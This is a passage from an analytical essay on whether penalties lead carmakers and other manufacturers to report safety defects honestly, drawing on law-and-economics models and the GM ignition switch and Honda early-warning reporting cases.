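# Do fines, lawsuits and lost reputation make companies honest about safety incidents? Evidence from cars, medicines and aviation

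## How penalties are meant to make a company report honestly

In most industrial countries, a company that makes cars, medicines or aircraft must tell a government regulator when it learns that one of its products may be dangerous. The American regulators are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for road vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for civil aviation. They can press a company to repair a product, withdraw it or warn its users, but only once they know about the problem. The company usually knows first, because its staff handle the warranty claims, trial records and letters from injured customers, often years before an outsider sees the connection between them.

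Reporting a safety problem to the regulator can be expensive, because recalls cost money, warnings reduce sales, and both invite lawsuits. Legislators therefore set fines for failing to report, courts award damages to injured people, and customers may switch to other companies. Since the late 1960s, economists and lawyers have studied whether these penalties are enough to make companies report honestly, mostly by asking what a company that cared only about money would do. The question now also applies to AI developers, who have begun to disclose incidents of their own.

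### Why regulators depend on companies' own reports

Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argued that the government often cannot detect wrongdoing at large firms by itself at a reasonable cost, so it has to induce the firms to look for wrongdoing and report what they find. Outsiders do seem to miss a lot, although estimates of how much are rough. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies ever come to light, and note that discovery often depends on chance events such as a plane crash, a whistleblower or a bankruptcy. That estimate covers fraud rather than safety defects, and any estimate of undetected wrongdoing is indirect.

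Regulators can easily police a few kinds of report. American power plants, for example, must report key pollutants every hour, and a plant pays a penalty just for lacking a working reporting system. Steering faults and rare side effects are harder to police because no comparable system measures them.

Misreporting here means any failure to tell a regulator the truth on time. A company can leave an incident out of its reports, report it late, or send the regulator an account that its own staff know to be wrong. Each kind leaves different evidence. A regulator can compare a false statement with the company's internal records, and a late report has a date on it, but an omission leaves the regulator with no document to question.

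A company may also fail to look for defects. If nobody analyses the crash data, nobody learns of the defect, and the company may have nothing it was obliged to report. The public is no safer than if the company had found the defect and hidden it. Much of the argument below depends on this case, because a penalty that deters companies from hiding defects can also discourage them from looking for any.

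### When concealment pays

The usual starting point is the work of the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose the offence yields an income Y, the punishment is worth f in money, and the probability of conviction is p. The offender then expects

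p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction, or utility, that a given sum brings. Becker meant this to cover white-collar offences and tax evasion as well as robbery.

For a company that weighs only expected money, the choice of whether to report a known defect comes down to a short inequality. Call the cost of reporting C. Call the detection probability p, meaning the chance that someone outside the company discovers what it did not report. Call everything the company loses on discovery L. Concealment pays when

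C > p × L

The right-hand side is the expected penalty: the loss if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

In a simple example, a carmaker that finds a defect would have to pay for a $100 million recall if it reported the problem. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, and the company then pays for the recall plus a fine F and lost business R. The expected cost of silence is 20% of ($100 million + F + R), so reporting is cheaper only if F and R together exceed $400 million. With a fine of $35 million and no lost business, discovery would cost the company $135 million, and reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above about 74%.

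The fine and lost business must outweigh the recall cost multiplied by the odds against discovery, which is why the threshold climbs so steeply as detection becomes less likely:

| Detection probability | F + R at which a $100 million recall and silence cost the same |
|---|---|
| 74% | about $35 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 10% | $900 million |
| 5% | $1,900 million |

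R stands for the reputational penalty, the business a company loses because customers, investors, suppliers or staff trust it less, excluding fines and damages. Researchers have tried to measure it from share prices. R includes only the extra loss from having hidden the defect, since an honest recall can also frighten buyers away. If news of the defect would cost the carmaker $50 million in sales however it came out, reporting costs $150 million, and the threshold at 20% detection rises from $400 million to $600 million. A hidden defect keeps injuring people, so the damages the company would face if it were discovered grow with time, and the chance of discovery probably grows too. But a company that postpones a recall also delays paying for it, and has fewer cars to repair because some will have been scrapped.

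A regulator can raise the expected penalty by increasing either the fine or the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a harm of $1,000 and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine should be $4,000. A fine of $10,000 with a one-in-ten chance deters just as well if offenders are indifferent to risk, and it requires fewer inspectors. On this reasoning, a small agency could keep a large industry honest by imposing very large fines on rare occasions.

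Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In the model, this holds only for offenders who like risk. Fines are also limited by a statutory cap, the largest fine that a law allows for a violation or a related series of violations. Once the fine, F, has reached the cap, only better detection or a greater loss of business can give a company more reason to report.

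### A lower price for those who come forward

So far, the company that reports has paid only for its recall. Regulators often want to punish the underlying failure too, so they must decide how much to fine a company that reports. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) worked out the limit in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, the authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those it finds to have done harm. Anyone who has done harm may instead report it and pay a sanction r. People report if r is no greater than p × s, the expected sanction for staying silent, and otherwise keep quiet. For example, if a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $500 million, an authority that wants companies to report can fine those that do at most $100 million.

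Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting r exactly at that limit. Offenders then pay as much on average as before, so no more people commit the harmful act. The authority saves money because it has to examine only those who did not report, and offenders who report pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty.

Under this rule, leniency persuades the carmaker to report only if the penalty for silence is already heavy. Suppose F and R total $600 million. Silence then costs an expected $140 million (20% of $700 million), while reporting costs $100 million for the recall, so the regulator can fine a company that comes forward up to $40 million before silence becomes cheaper. If F and R total $400 million, silence and reporting cost the same, and any fine would make silence cheaper. Below $400 million, even waiving the fine entirely fails, because the recall alone costs more than silence.

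For this reason, some statutes penalize failure to report an incident separately from the incident itself. Kaplow and Shavell cite the American law on hazardous substances, under which failure to report a release can lead to a fine or prison, regardless of any penalty for the release.

### The firm that would rather not know

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know what they have done, but a company with fifty thousand employees may not know what its staff have done and has to spend money to find out. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) points out that heavy liability can discourage it from trying. American law generally holds a firm liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even when they break company rules. A firm that monitors its staff will prevent some of those crimes, which reduces its expected penalties.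 It will also uncover others and create records of them that prosecutors can demand, which increases its expected penalties. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the firm is better off not monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offence with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine, F. With monitoring, three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. No value of F makes monitoring worthwhile, and raising F increases the difference between the two expected costs.

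The result depends on the numbers. In another variant that Arlen and Kraakman give, monitoring leaves two offenders and a detection probability of 1/3. The firm then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so a large enough fine will persuade it to monitor, though the fine has to be larger than the harm alone would justify. Their subject is mainly deliberate misconduct, such as brokers misleading customers on the telephone, but they hold that the same structure suits accidental harm where the law makes firms pay regardless of fault. A carmaker deciding whether to have engineers search its warranty claims for a pattern faces a similar calculation. It may have more reason to monitor than the brokers' firm does, because catching a defect early can spare it years of injuries and the resulting lawsuits.

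Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty that is reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Complete forgiveness would also get firms to monitor, but a firm that owed nothing after doing its duty would no longer pay for the harm it causes, and would make too much of the dangerous product. They therefore keep a substantial residual penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, and add a further penalty for firms that neglect their duties. This is demanding for courts, which must decide what counts as adequate monitoring in an industry they may not understand. Arlen and Kraakman accept this, but argue that even a badly drafted duty will produce some monitoring, while liability alone may produce none.

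The United States had already tried a similar approach in its 1991 sentencing guidelines, which offered convicted companies a lower fine if they had an effective compliance programme, reported themselves or cooperated. Arlen judged the discounts too small to offset the added risk of punishment. They were smallest, in percentage terms, for large firms whose managers took part in the crime, the firms where prosecutors most need inside help. Crimes by listed companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which is consistent with Arlen's view but doesn't prove it. From 1999 the Justice Department went further and encouraged prosecutors to spare cooperative firms a conviction. Prosecutors often do this through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge and drop it if the company meets certain conditions, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they agree not to pursue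 a charge on similar terms.

### Coffee's reply, and a newer doubt about leniency

Critics of corporate criminal liability have used Arlen's point to argue for leniency towards companies, adding that fines punish innocent shareholders. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, replied that companies are far from being punished too much. Fines on listed companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value, according to figures Coffee takes from the legal scholar Brandon Garrett. On the harm to shareholders, Coffee argued that most stock in large American companies now belongs to institutions, which spread the loss widely and have the votes to replace a board.

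Coffee also says that companies hardly ever report themselves. Of more than 3,000 organisations sentenced under the guidelines, only five received credit for self-reporting, which suggests that the sentencing discount itself did very little. But the figure is weaker evidence for Coffee's claim than it looks, because it covers only convicted organisations. Arlen had pointed out a decade earlier that most firms which come forward seem to avoid conviction, so the count leaves out any that reported themselves and reached an agreement instead.

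Coffee proposes keeping the penalties but granting leniency less easily. By some estimates, a compliance programme can cut a fine by as much as 95%, even though it failed to prevent the offence. Coffee would reserve large rewards for companies that turn themselves in and name the people responsible. Coffee cites the Justice Department's treatment of price-fixing cartels, where the first member to confess gets immunity and the rest get none. This approach may not work as well for safety defects, because a cartel member has to fear that a partner will confess first, while a manufacturer hiding its own defect has no partner to fear.

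Coffee and Arlen disagree less than their quarrel suggests. In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) defends corporate criminal liability against scholars who would leave everything to the civil courts. Her objection was always to a penalty that is the same whether or not a firm looks for wrongdoing.

Admati and colleagues raise a problem for both of them. They assume that fines are too low, so misconduct pays, and ask what effect a discount on the fine has. In one of their numerical examples, the authorities have a 40% chance of catching the misconduct in each period. They take 10% off the fine for every five percentage points that a company's compliance programme adds to that chance, up to a maximum of 40% off. The company chooses a programme that raises the chance to 60%, which earns it the full discount. Its misconduct then lasts 1.7 periods on average instead of 2.5. But each period of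 misconduct is more profitable, so the company does nearly three times as much, and expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7 units. If the authorities had required the same programme without offering a discount, expected harm would have fallen to 5.1 units.

These numbers are invented, and if the fine is halved, the same discounts reduce harm. The mechanism also fits deliberate fraud better than an unintended defect, although lower penalties could make a firm less careful at the design stage. Admati and colleagues do show that a discount can be too generous. Kaplow and Shavell's rule already implied this, because if offenders who report pay less than the expected sanction for silence, the expected penalty for the offence falls. Recent American policy leans towards discounts that are too generous. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report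 themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage. A year later federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered freedom from prosecution and fines even to companies whose fraud a whistleblower or the press had already exposed. It is hard to see what the public gains from this, since such a company has little left to reveal.

### What a firm can pay, and who decides

Every scheme above needs a heavy penalty for silence, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Kaplow and Shavell's model therefore caps the sanction at the offender's wealth. Suppose the carmaker in the earlier example is worth $1 billion in total and the chance of discovery is 5%. Discovery can cost its owners at most $1 billion, so silence costs them at most $50 million on average, compared with $100 million for the recall. A fine of $1.9 billion would be the right size in theory, but it would not change the decision because the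 company could not pay it. A company worth only $80 million is in an even worse position, because the recall would certainly ruin it, while concealment offers a 95% chance of survival.

Judges become reluctant to raise a fine well before it would bankrupt the company, because the company's lawyers will tell them that a large fine means closed plants and lost jobs. Coffee suggests collecting the largest fines in newly issued shares, so that shareholders bear the loss and the company keeps its cash for wages and suppliers. That would make large penalties easier to impose, but they still could not exceed the company's value.

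The other limit is that managers make the company's decisions, and their personal gains and losses differ from the company's. Imagine an executive at the carmaker in the case where F and R come to $600 million, so that the company does better by reporting. The recall would wipe out the executive's $2 million bonus this year. Discovery would cost the executive $5 million in future pay, but there is only a 10% chance of it happening before a planned move to another firm. Reporting therefore costs the executive $2 million, while silence costs an expected $500,000. Arlen and Kraakman describe real managers in a similar position, who may have retired or changed employers by the time anyone finds out.

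Senior managers can also deliberately avoid learning about problems. Coffee observes that they can push junior staff to hit targets without asking how, and face little risk of conviction because prosecutors must usually prove intent. Regulators sometimes try to get reports directly from the people who see a problem first, as aviation authorities do when they protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

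Admati and colleagues show how shareholders can undo the effect of fining managers personally. If concealment is profitable, the company can give an executive a larger stake in the profits to offset the risk of a fine, or can insure the executive against it. Coffee would instead bar a convicted company from paying its senior executives more than modest share-based bonuses during a period of probation, whether or not anyone can prove what each of them knew.

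## General Motors' ignition switch and its delayed recall

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM engineers had known the switch was weak before the first of these cars went on sale in 2002. The case is unusually well documented. GM hired a former federal prosecutor to investigate, the Justice Department got the company to admit to a long statement of facts, and government auditors examined why NHTSA had missed the problem. GM's slides include its estimate of the recall's cost.

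### A five-day deadline with a flexible start

A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. The industry usually calls filing this notice a recall. According to NHTSA's settlement with GM, a company that broke the rule at the time owed up to $7,000 per vehicle, with a statutory cap of $35 million for a related series of violations. A carmaker could reach that cap with 5,000 cars, so the maximum fine was no higher for hiding a defect in five million.

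Reporting late was not a crime in itself. Prosecutors noted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), the court filing that contains GM's admissions, that Congress had attached no criminal penalty to the reporting duty. Even an egregious failure to report became criminal only if the company broke another federal law in the process.

The deadline also depends on when a company decides that a defect affects safety. At GM a committee of three vice presidents made that decision, and no employee had authority to report a defect without it. The committee voted for a recall on Friday 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA the following Friday, the fifth working day, so it was on time if the deadline ran from the vote. Prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012, when some staff already knew that the switch could disable the airbags, which made GM about 20 months late. A deadline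 that runs from a vote gives a company a reason to delay the vote, just as Arlen's firm has a reason not to monitor its staff.

### Why the key slipped

A small spring-loaded plunger inside the switch holds the key in the "Run" position while the car is moving. GM's specification required a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from there to "Accessory", the position that powers the radio with the engine off. The plunger in the early switches was too short to give that much resistance. In *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014), the failure-analysis firm McSwain Engineering compared a switch from the 2005 model year, which turned at about 9 newton-centimetres, with a newer replacement part, which turned at almost 18.

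A driver's knee or a rough road could knock the key out of position. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of slides for the recall committee, calculates how much weight on the key would turn it. At a resistance of 10 newton-centimetres, about two pounds was enough. An ordinary set of keys weighs a tenth of that, but a hard pothole could make it pull with more than two and a half pounds of force.

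When the key slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that controls the airbags also lost power, so the airbags would not inflate if the car then ran off the road and hit a tree.

### From the first tests to the recall

The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell below the specification. The GM engineer in charge approved it anyway, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and did not want to delay production. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, launched in 2002, and in the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004. Drivers complained of stalling almost at once. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off.

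GM's engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later, after deciding that no remedy offered "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a better key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), staff had classed stalling as a customer satisfaction issue because they thought a driver could still steer to the roadside. If they had classed it as a safety problem, the cost of a repair would not have mattered. Instead, GM sent its dealers a bulletin suggesting lighter key rings and an insert for the key, which only about 430 customers received.

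In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one with a longer plunger. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), which draws on GM's engineering documents, puts the cost at 90 cents a part and about $400,000 in tooling. Against GM's usual practice, the engineer kept the old part number. New cars got the safer switch, but GM did nothing for those already on the road, and nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with newer cars, but they could not work out why because the parts list showed the same switch throughout. When one of them asked the engineer in 2012, he said that nothing relevant had changed.

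People outside GM connected the switch to the airbags much earlier. In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers died wrote that the key had probably slipped and disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same view that April. GM had a copy of the trooper's report in its files that year, but no engineer working on the switch recalled seeing it before 2014.

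Lawsuits by crash victims eventually led GM's lawyers to meet the company's product investigators in July 2011, and an investigator took up the case the next month. In spring 2012, a group of GM staff visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt, and sent someone to a bait shop for a fish-weighing scale to measure the force needed. They returned in May with proper instruments and confirmed that, in most of the cars they tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned more easily than the specification allowed.

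The change to the switch came to light through a lawsuit over a 29-year-old woman who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in March 2010. The lawyer for her family, the Meltons, contacted Mark Hood, a consultant at McSwain, in October 2012, according to the engineers' professional body NSPE. At a deposition in April 2013, the lawyer produced X-rays of two switches with plungers of different lengths. The GM engineer still denied knowing of any change, but he took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM settled with the family that August, and its supplier confirmed the change in writing in October.

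Even then GM took three more months to decide on a recall. On 7 November 2013 its staff told NHTSA that the company took an average of 13 days to reach a decision once a defect entered the formal recall process. The ignition switch had entered that process two days earlier, and GM took 87 days to decide. Its first recall covered about 700,000 cars. After the press criticised the recall's scope, GM extended it to other models, bringing the total to 2.59 million cars (Bloomberg, 2015).

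### A decade of failure and twenty months of concealment

Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor hired by GM, interviewed more than 230 people and concluded that the delay came mostly from incompetence. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told senators that the engineers who studied the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags. Committees then argued over whether a repair was worth the money. Valukas found that nobody showed urgency as deaths accumulated, and that top executives did not hear of the problem until December 2013.

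GM paid for this account, and some victims' relatives doubted it. Valukas also later helped represent GM in its agreement with prosecutors. But prosecutors had their own powers to obtain evidence, and they limited their charges to the period from spring 2012 to February 2014, which supports the distinction Valukas drew. They may have had other reasons to exclude the earlier years. GM had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and in the agreement, the new company explicitly does not accept responsibility for what the old one did.

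GM was not fully open with NHTSA in the earlier years either. It admitted that a manager deliberately kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the agency's attention. The manager apparently did not know about the airbags, and NHTSA had agreed that a stall was not always a safety defect.

From spring 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could cause deaths and handled the matter "offline", outside the normal recall process. They wanted a repair that customers would accept, enough parts for it, and an answer to every question NHTSA might ask. GM staff twice gave NHTSA presentations during this period on how promptly the company dealt with defects. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch, under a GM certificate that covered the ignition system. One more person died in a crash that GM attributes to the defect.

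GM does not seem to have planned to hide the defect for good. By December 2013 everyone involved understood that a recall was inevitable, but the official running the process still argued that GM should not announce a defect before it could repair the cars. GM's choice was whether to report the defect immediately or in a few months, and the fine gave it almost no reason to hurry. Because hundreds of thousands of cars were affected, the potential fine reached the $35 million cap as soon as the deadline passed. Further delay could not increase it, but did expose GM to more lawsuits.

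Before 2012, a larger fine for concealment might have achieved little, because engineers who had classified the problem as a customer satisfaction issue did not think they were concealing anything. A penalty could have changed their behaviour only by making GM examine its own crash records more closely, a duty that Arlen and Kraakman wanted courts to enforce.

### What NHTSA had in its files

NHTSA had much of the evidence it needed. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, audited the agency's handling of the case. The audit report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), found that GM had sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models since 2003, and the public had sent 9,266 complaints. Many of these may not have concerned the switch, but some described the defect exactly.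 In June 2005 a Cobalt owner wrote that the slightest touch of the key could shut off the moving car, and called it a recall issue.

NHTSA came closest to identifying the defect in 2007. That June, GM gave it the Wisconsin trooper's report, filed under a code for crashes involving none of the vehicle systems on NHTSA's list. Two NHTSA employees read the report, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One noticed that the key had been in Accessory, but blamed the airbag failure on the delay between the car's first and last impacts. NHTSA's own crash investigators had also suggested the ignition switch as a possible cause, but the defects office apparently never reviewed their report.

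In September 2007 a member of the defects office proposed investigating airbags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal two months later without recording its reasons. Staff told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood the technology and believed the airbags didn't inflate because the drivers wore no seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An investigator had also calculated that complaints were no more frequent than for similar cars. The panel asked for someone to monitor the issue, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and the division chief did not reassign the task.

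The calculation about similar cars was defensible. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), an earlier set of slides for the recall committee, lists 23 crashes in which the airbags allegedly failed, among about 618,000 cars on American roads. That is roughly one crash a year for every 200,000 cars. A regulator who only counts complaints can easily miss a fault this rare. To find it, someone who understood how airbags work had to read the individual crash reports.

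NHTSA had few people who could review reports of possible defects. In 2014 one employee screened about 330 complaints a day, while spending half the day on other work, and set aside nine in ten. Three of the staff who assessed airbag complaints had no training in airbags. From 2012 GM submitted most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and the agency noticed only after the recall. Its staff had read one of the 13 airbag reports from that period that auditors thought might concern the switch.

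The agency also did little to check what carmakers sent. It could inspect their records to verify their routine reports, but had never done so, and the head of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". Carmakers had to sort faults into 24 categories, although a car has some 15,000 components. GM filed one employee's account of a knee switching off a car under engine problems, and a very similar account under electrical problems. NHTSA staff believed that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have, so their findings do not clear the company.

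The bereaved Melton family's lawyer discovered the change of part, which NHTSA had missed, after paying an engineer to examine two switches. Lawsuits are an unreliable way to find defects because a company can pay to end them. In 2011 GM settled a case over a death in Tennessee three months after one of its engineers had linked the airbag failure to the position of the ignition switch. If the Meltons had settled before the deposition, the change of part might have stayed hidden for longer.

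### What the delay cost GM

In May 2014 GM signed a consent order with NHTSA, accepting the regulator's penalties and conditions without a trial. The $35 million fine was the maximum NHTSA could impose, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) called it a record. In September 2015 GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department and forfeited $900 million. Because late reporting was not a crime, prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud against car buyers. GM also paid compensation to victims and private settlements.

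| Cost to GM | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA penalty, 2014 | $35 million | Reporting the defect late |
| Deferred prosecution agreement, 2015 | $900 million | Deceiving NHTSA and car buyers |
| Victim compensation fund | Hundreds of millions of dollars by September 2015 | Deaths and injuries |
| Settlement with the Melton family, 2013 | $5 million | The death in Georgia |

GM would have owed part of the compensation even if it had reported the defect promptly, since some people had died before anyone at the company understood the danger. The fund also showed that GM's own count was incomplete. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch might have stopped a front airbag from inflating, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries.

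The recall itself was cheap by comparison. In slides from around December 2013, GM estimated that recalling the first group of 709,741 cars would cost $14.2 million if dealers only fitted key inserts and $37.7 million if they replaced the switches. A revised plan came to $41.3 million for 778,563 cars. At the same cost per car, about $53, recalling the eventual 2.59 million would have cost roughly $140 million. The $35 million cap on fines was slightly below the cost of new switches for the first group and about a quarter of the cost for all the cars. GM was the largest carmaker in the world in 2012, and a fine of that size could hardly have deterred it.

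An early recall would have cost even less. About 430,000 of the cars built up to the 2005 model year were still in use when GM made its estimates. Allowing for cars that had been scrapped by then, replacing the switches at the end of that model year might have cost around $25 million.

Applying the previous section's inequality to these figures shows how weak the cap was. If GM expected discovery to cost it only the recall and the maximum fine, silence about the first group of cars was cheaper unless the chance of discovery was above 52%. For all 2.59 million cars, the threshold was 80%. Adding the $900 million lowers the thresholds to about 4% and 13%. With hindsight, then, silence had a higher expected cost than a recall even if GM thought discovery unlikely.

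However, nobody at GM could have predicted the $900 million penalty from the safety statute in 2012, and the people who delayed the recall did not have to pay it. GM dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged no individuals. Customers did not obviously punish the company either. Michigan Public (2015) reported that GM's American sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the scandal. Sales might have risen further without the scandal, and studies of share prices measure the reputational penalty better.

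### Whether other carmakers then reported sooner

The American car industry set a new record for recalls in 2014. GM alone recalled more than 30 million vehicles, many of them for other faulty ignition switches. The timing only partly supports the idea that punishment caused this surge. Carmakers may have been reacting to the criminal investigation or the hearings in Congress, but not to the $900 million forfeiture, which wasn't announced until September 2015.

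Detection may also have improved for reasons unrelated to fines, which would have encouraged companies to report defects. The number of complaints reaching NHTSA each day rose by about half between 2013 and 2014, perhaps because the news prompted drivers to complain. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how quickly companies recall defective cars. A company can recall more cars because it reports serious defects earlier, because it clears a backlog of old ones, or because it starts recalling cars for trivial faults. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know when each company first learned of each defect, which usually emerges only from an investigation as thorough as the GM one.

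Congress raised the cap after the surge had started, so the higher cap cannot explain it either. Congress authorised the new maximum penalties in the FAST Act, a transport law, and NHTSA (2016) put them into force. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalty* section sets the cap at $105 million. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum is now $27,874 a vehicle, up to a total of $139.4 million, according to the eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. For a case like GM's, the higher cap would cut the break-even chance of discovery from 80% to about 50% for all the cars. That is a real improvement, but a carmaker reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles, so the fine still gives it little reason to report a large defect this month rather than next year.

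Fines were already fairly common before the GM case. Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that six carmakers had been fined a total of $124.5 million in five years. GM's staff delayed the switch recall during those years. NHTSA was also slow to get better at catching future violations. A follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had drawn up a training plan for its investigators but not carried it out.

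In 2024, a decade after the switch recall and with the higher cap in force, NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford for recalling cars with defective rearview cameras too late and for giving inaccurate or incomplete recall information. Ford had to pay only $65 million of this at once. It could defer another $55 million, and had to spend the remaining $45 million on meeting the order's requirements, which included better systems for analysing safety data and a laboratory for testing electronics.

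NHTSA also ordered Ford to review every recall from the previous three years and file new ones where it had left cars out. Ford's lapse shows that neither GM's $900 million payment nor a fourfold rise in the penalty cap was enough to make every large carmaker report on time. It doesn't show that the higher penalties failed, because nobody can count the defects that other carmakers reported promptly for fear of them.

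## Honda's unreported deaths and injuries

For eleven years, Honda left out most of the death and injury claims that it had to send NHTSA every quarter, a more routine failure than GM's late reporting of a single defect. The agency fined Honda $70 million, a record at the time according to Glinton's *Honda Fined $70 Million For Underreporting Safety Issues*.

### What carmakers file each quarter

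Congress required quarterly early warning reports in the TREAD Act of 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles and the vehicles rolled over. Companies must file these reports whether or not they have decided that they have a defect, so that NHTSA can see a pattern of failures before the company admits to one. The five-day rule that GM broke applies only once a company decides that it has a defect.

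A company that makes at least 5,000 cars or light trucks a year must report each death or injury for which it has received a written claim, or a written notice alleging that a possible defect was the cause. It lists the vehicle, the date, the state, the number of people killed or hurt, and a code for the part allegedly at fault. It doesn't have to judge whether the allegation is true. It also reports the number of warranty claims, property damage claims, customer complaints and field reports. Field reports are accounts of failures from dealers and the company's own technicians, and the company must submit copies of those that dealers did not write. Complaints made only by telephone do not count as claims, and the company doesn't have to report on vehicles more than ten years old.

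NHTSA's analysts run statistical tests on these figures to find models with an unusual number of claims about one part. They can then ask the company for the underlying documents and refer a suspicious trend to colleagues, who may propose an investigation. The method depends on complete reports, because a carmaker that omits half its brake claims will seem to have half as many brake problems.

### How 1,729 claims went missing

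Honda's law department kept its injury claims in a database, with separate boxes for the dates of oral and written claims. When the reports began in 2003, Honda's programmers wrote software that sent a claim to the reporting office only if the "written" box contained a date. Klein (2014), in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, found that the assistants who filled in the boxes did not know this. Many files began with a telephone call, and nobody filled in the "written" box when a letter followed.

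The software also had to translate Honda's hundreds of complaint codes into about 20 broader ones for NHTSA. It could translate a detailed code such as "lack of anti-lock brakes", but the general heading "brakes" had no equivalent, so the software dropped the claim if an assistant chose only the heading.

These two faults explain 431 of the missing claims. Honda left out the other 1,298 because of how it interpreted the rule, as it told NHTSA in a sworn reply (Honda, 2014). It counted a document as a "notice" only if someone had sent it unprompted. If a customer telephoned about an injury and Honda's investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not count the report as a notice, even if the police blamed the car. In the *Consent Order*, its December 2014 settlement with NHTSA, Honda accepted that this interpretation was wrong.

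In a question-and-answer sheet, Honda (2014) denied that the omissions were deliberate and attributed them to "inadvertent data entry and computer programming errors". Such errors explain only a quarter of the missing claims, although Honda also admitted elsewhere in the sheet that it had misunderstood the law. According to the sheet, Honda had reported 1,144 death and injury claims over the same period, so about 60% of the total was missing. Since 2003, it had also left out whole categories of warranty claims, including free goodwill repairs and repairs to used cars it had certified.

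### Three years between discovery and disclosure

In 2011 a Honda employee noticed the problem with the date boxes and thought it might be affecting the reports, but apparently nobody followed this up. Around the end of that year, two NHTSA employees noticed that about half a dozen deaths or injuries were missing from the early warning database. The cases were on a list Honda had given NHTSA while recalling cars with airbags from the supplier Takata, whose inflators could burst. The two employees telephoned a Honda manager, who explained that two of the cars were too old to count and promised to look into the others. Honda never gave them an answer, and NHTSA apparently did not ask again.

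Honda changed its procedures in March 2012, when an office manager told the law department to log every injury claim as written, starting with those received since 1 January. Staff also retrieved just over 100 older files with neither date filled in and sent them for review. Klein's list of claims still unreported in 2014 includes those the reviewers had judged reportable, so Honda seems to have identified some missing claims in 2012 but not filed them. Some people in the law department knew more needed to be done. Klein could not establish why nobody did it, but suggested that each may have thought a colleague was dealing with it.

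Honda returned to the problem in September 2014, after the Takata airbags had become a national scandal. It commissioned Klein's audit and told NHTSA about the missing claims on 17 October. Formally this was self-reporting, but NHTSA staff had known for almost three years that claims were missing. By then regulators and Congress were also examining the Takata cases closely, so Honda could hardly have expected the omissions to stay hidden.

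### Why the fine was $70 million

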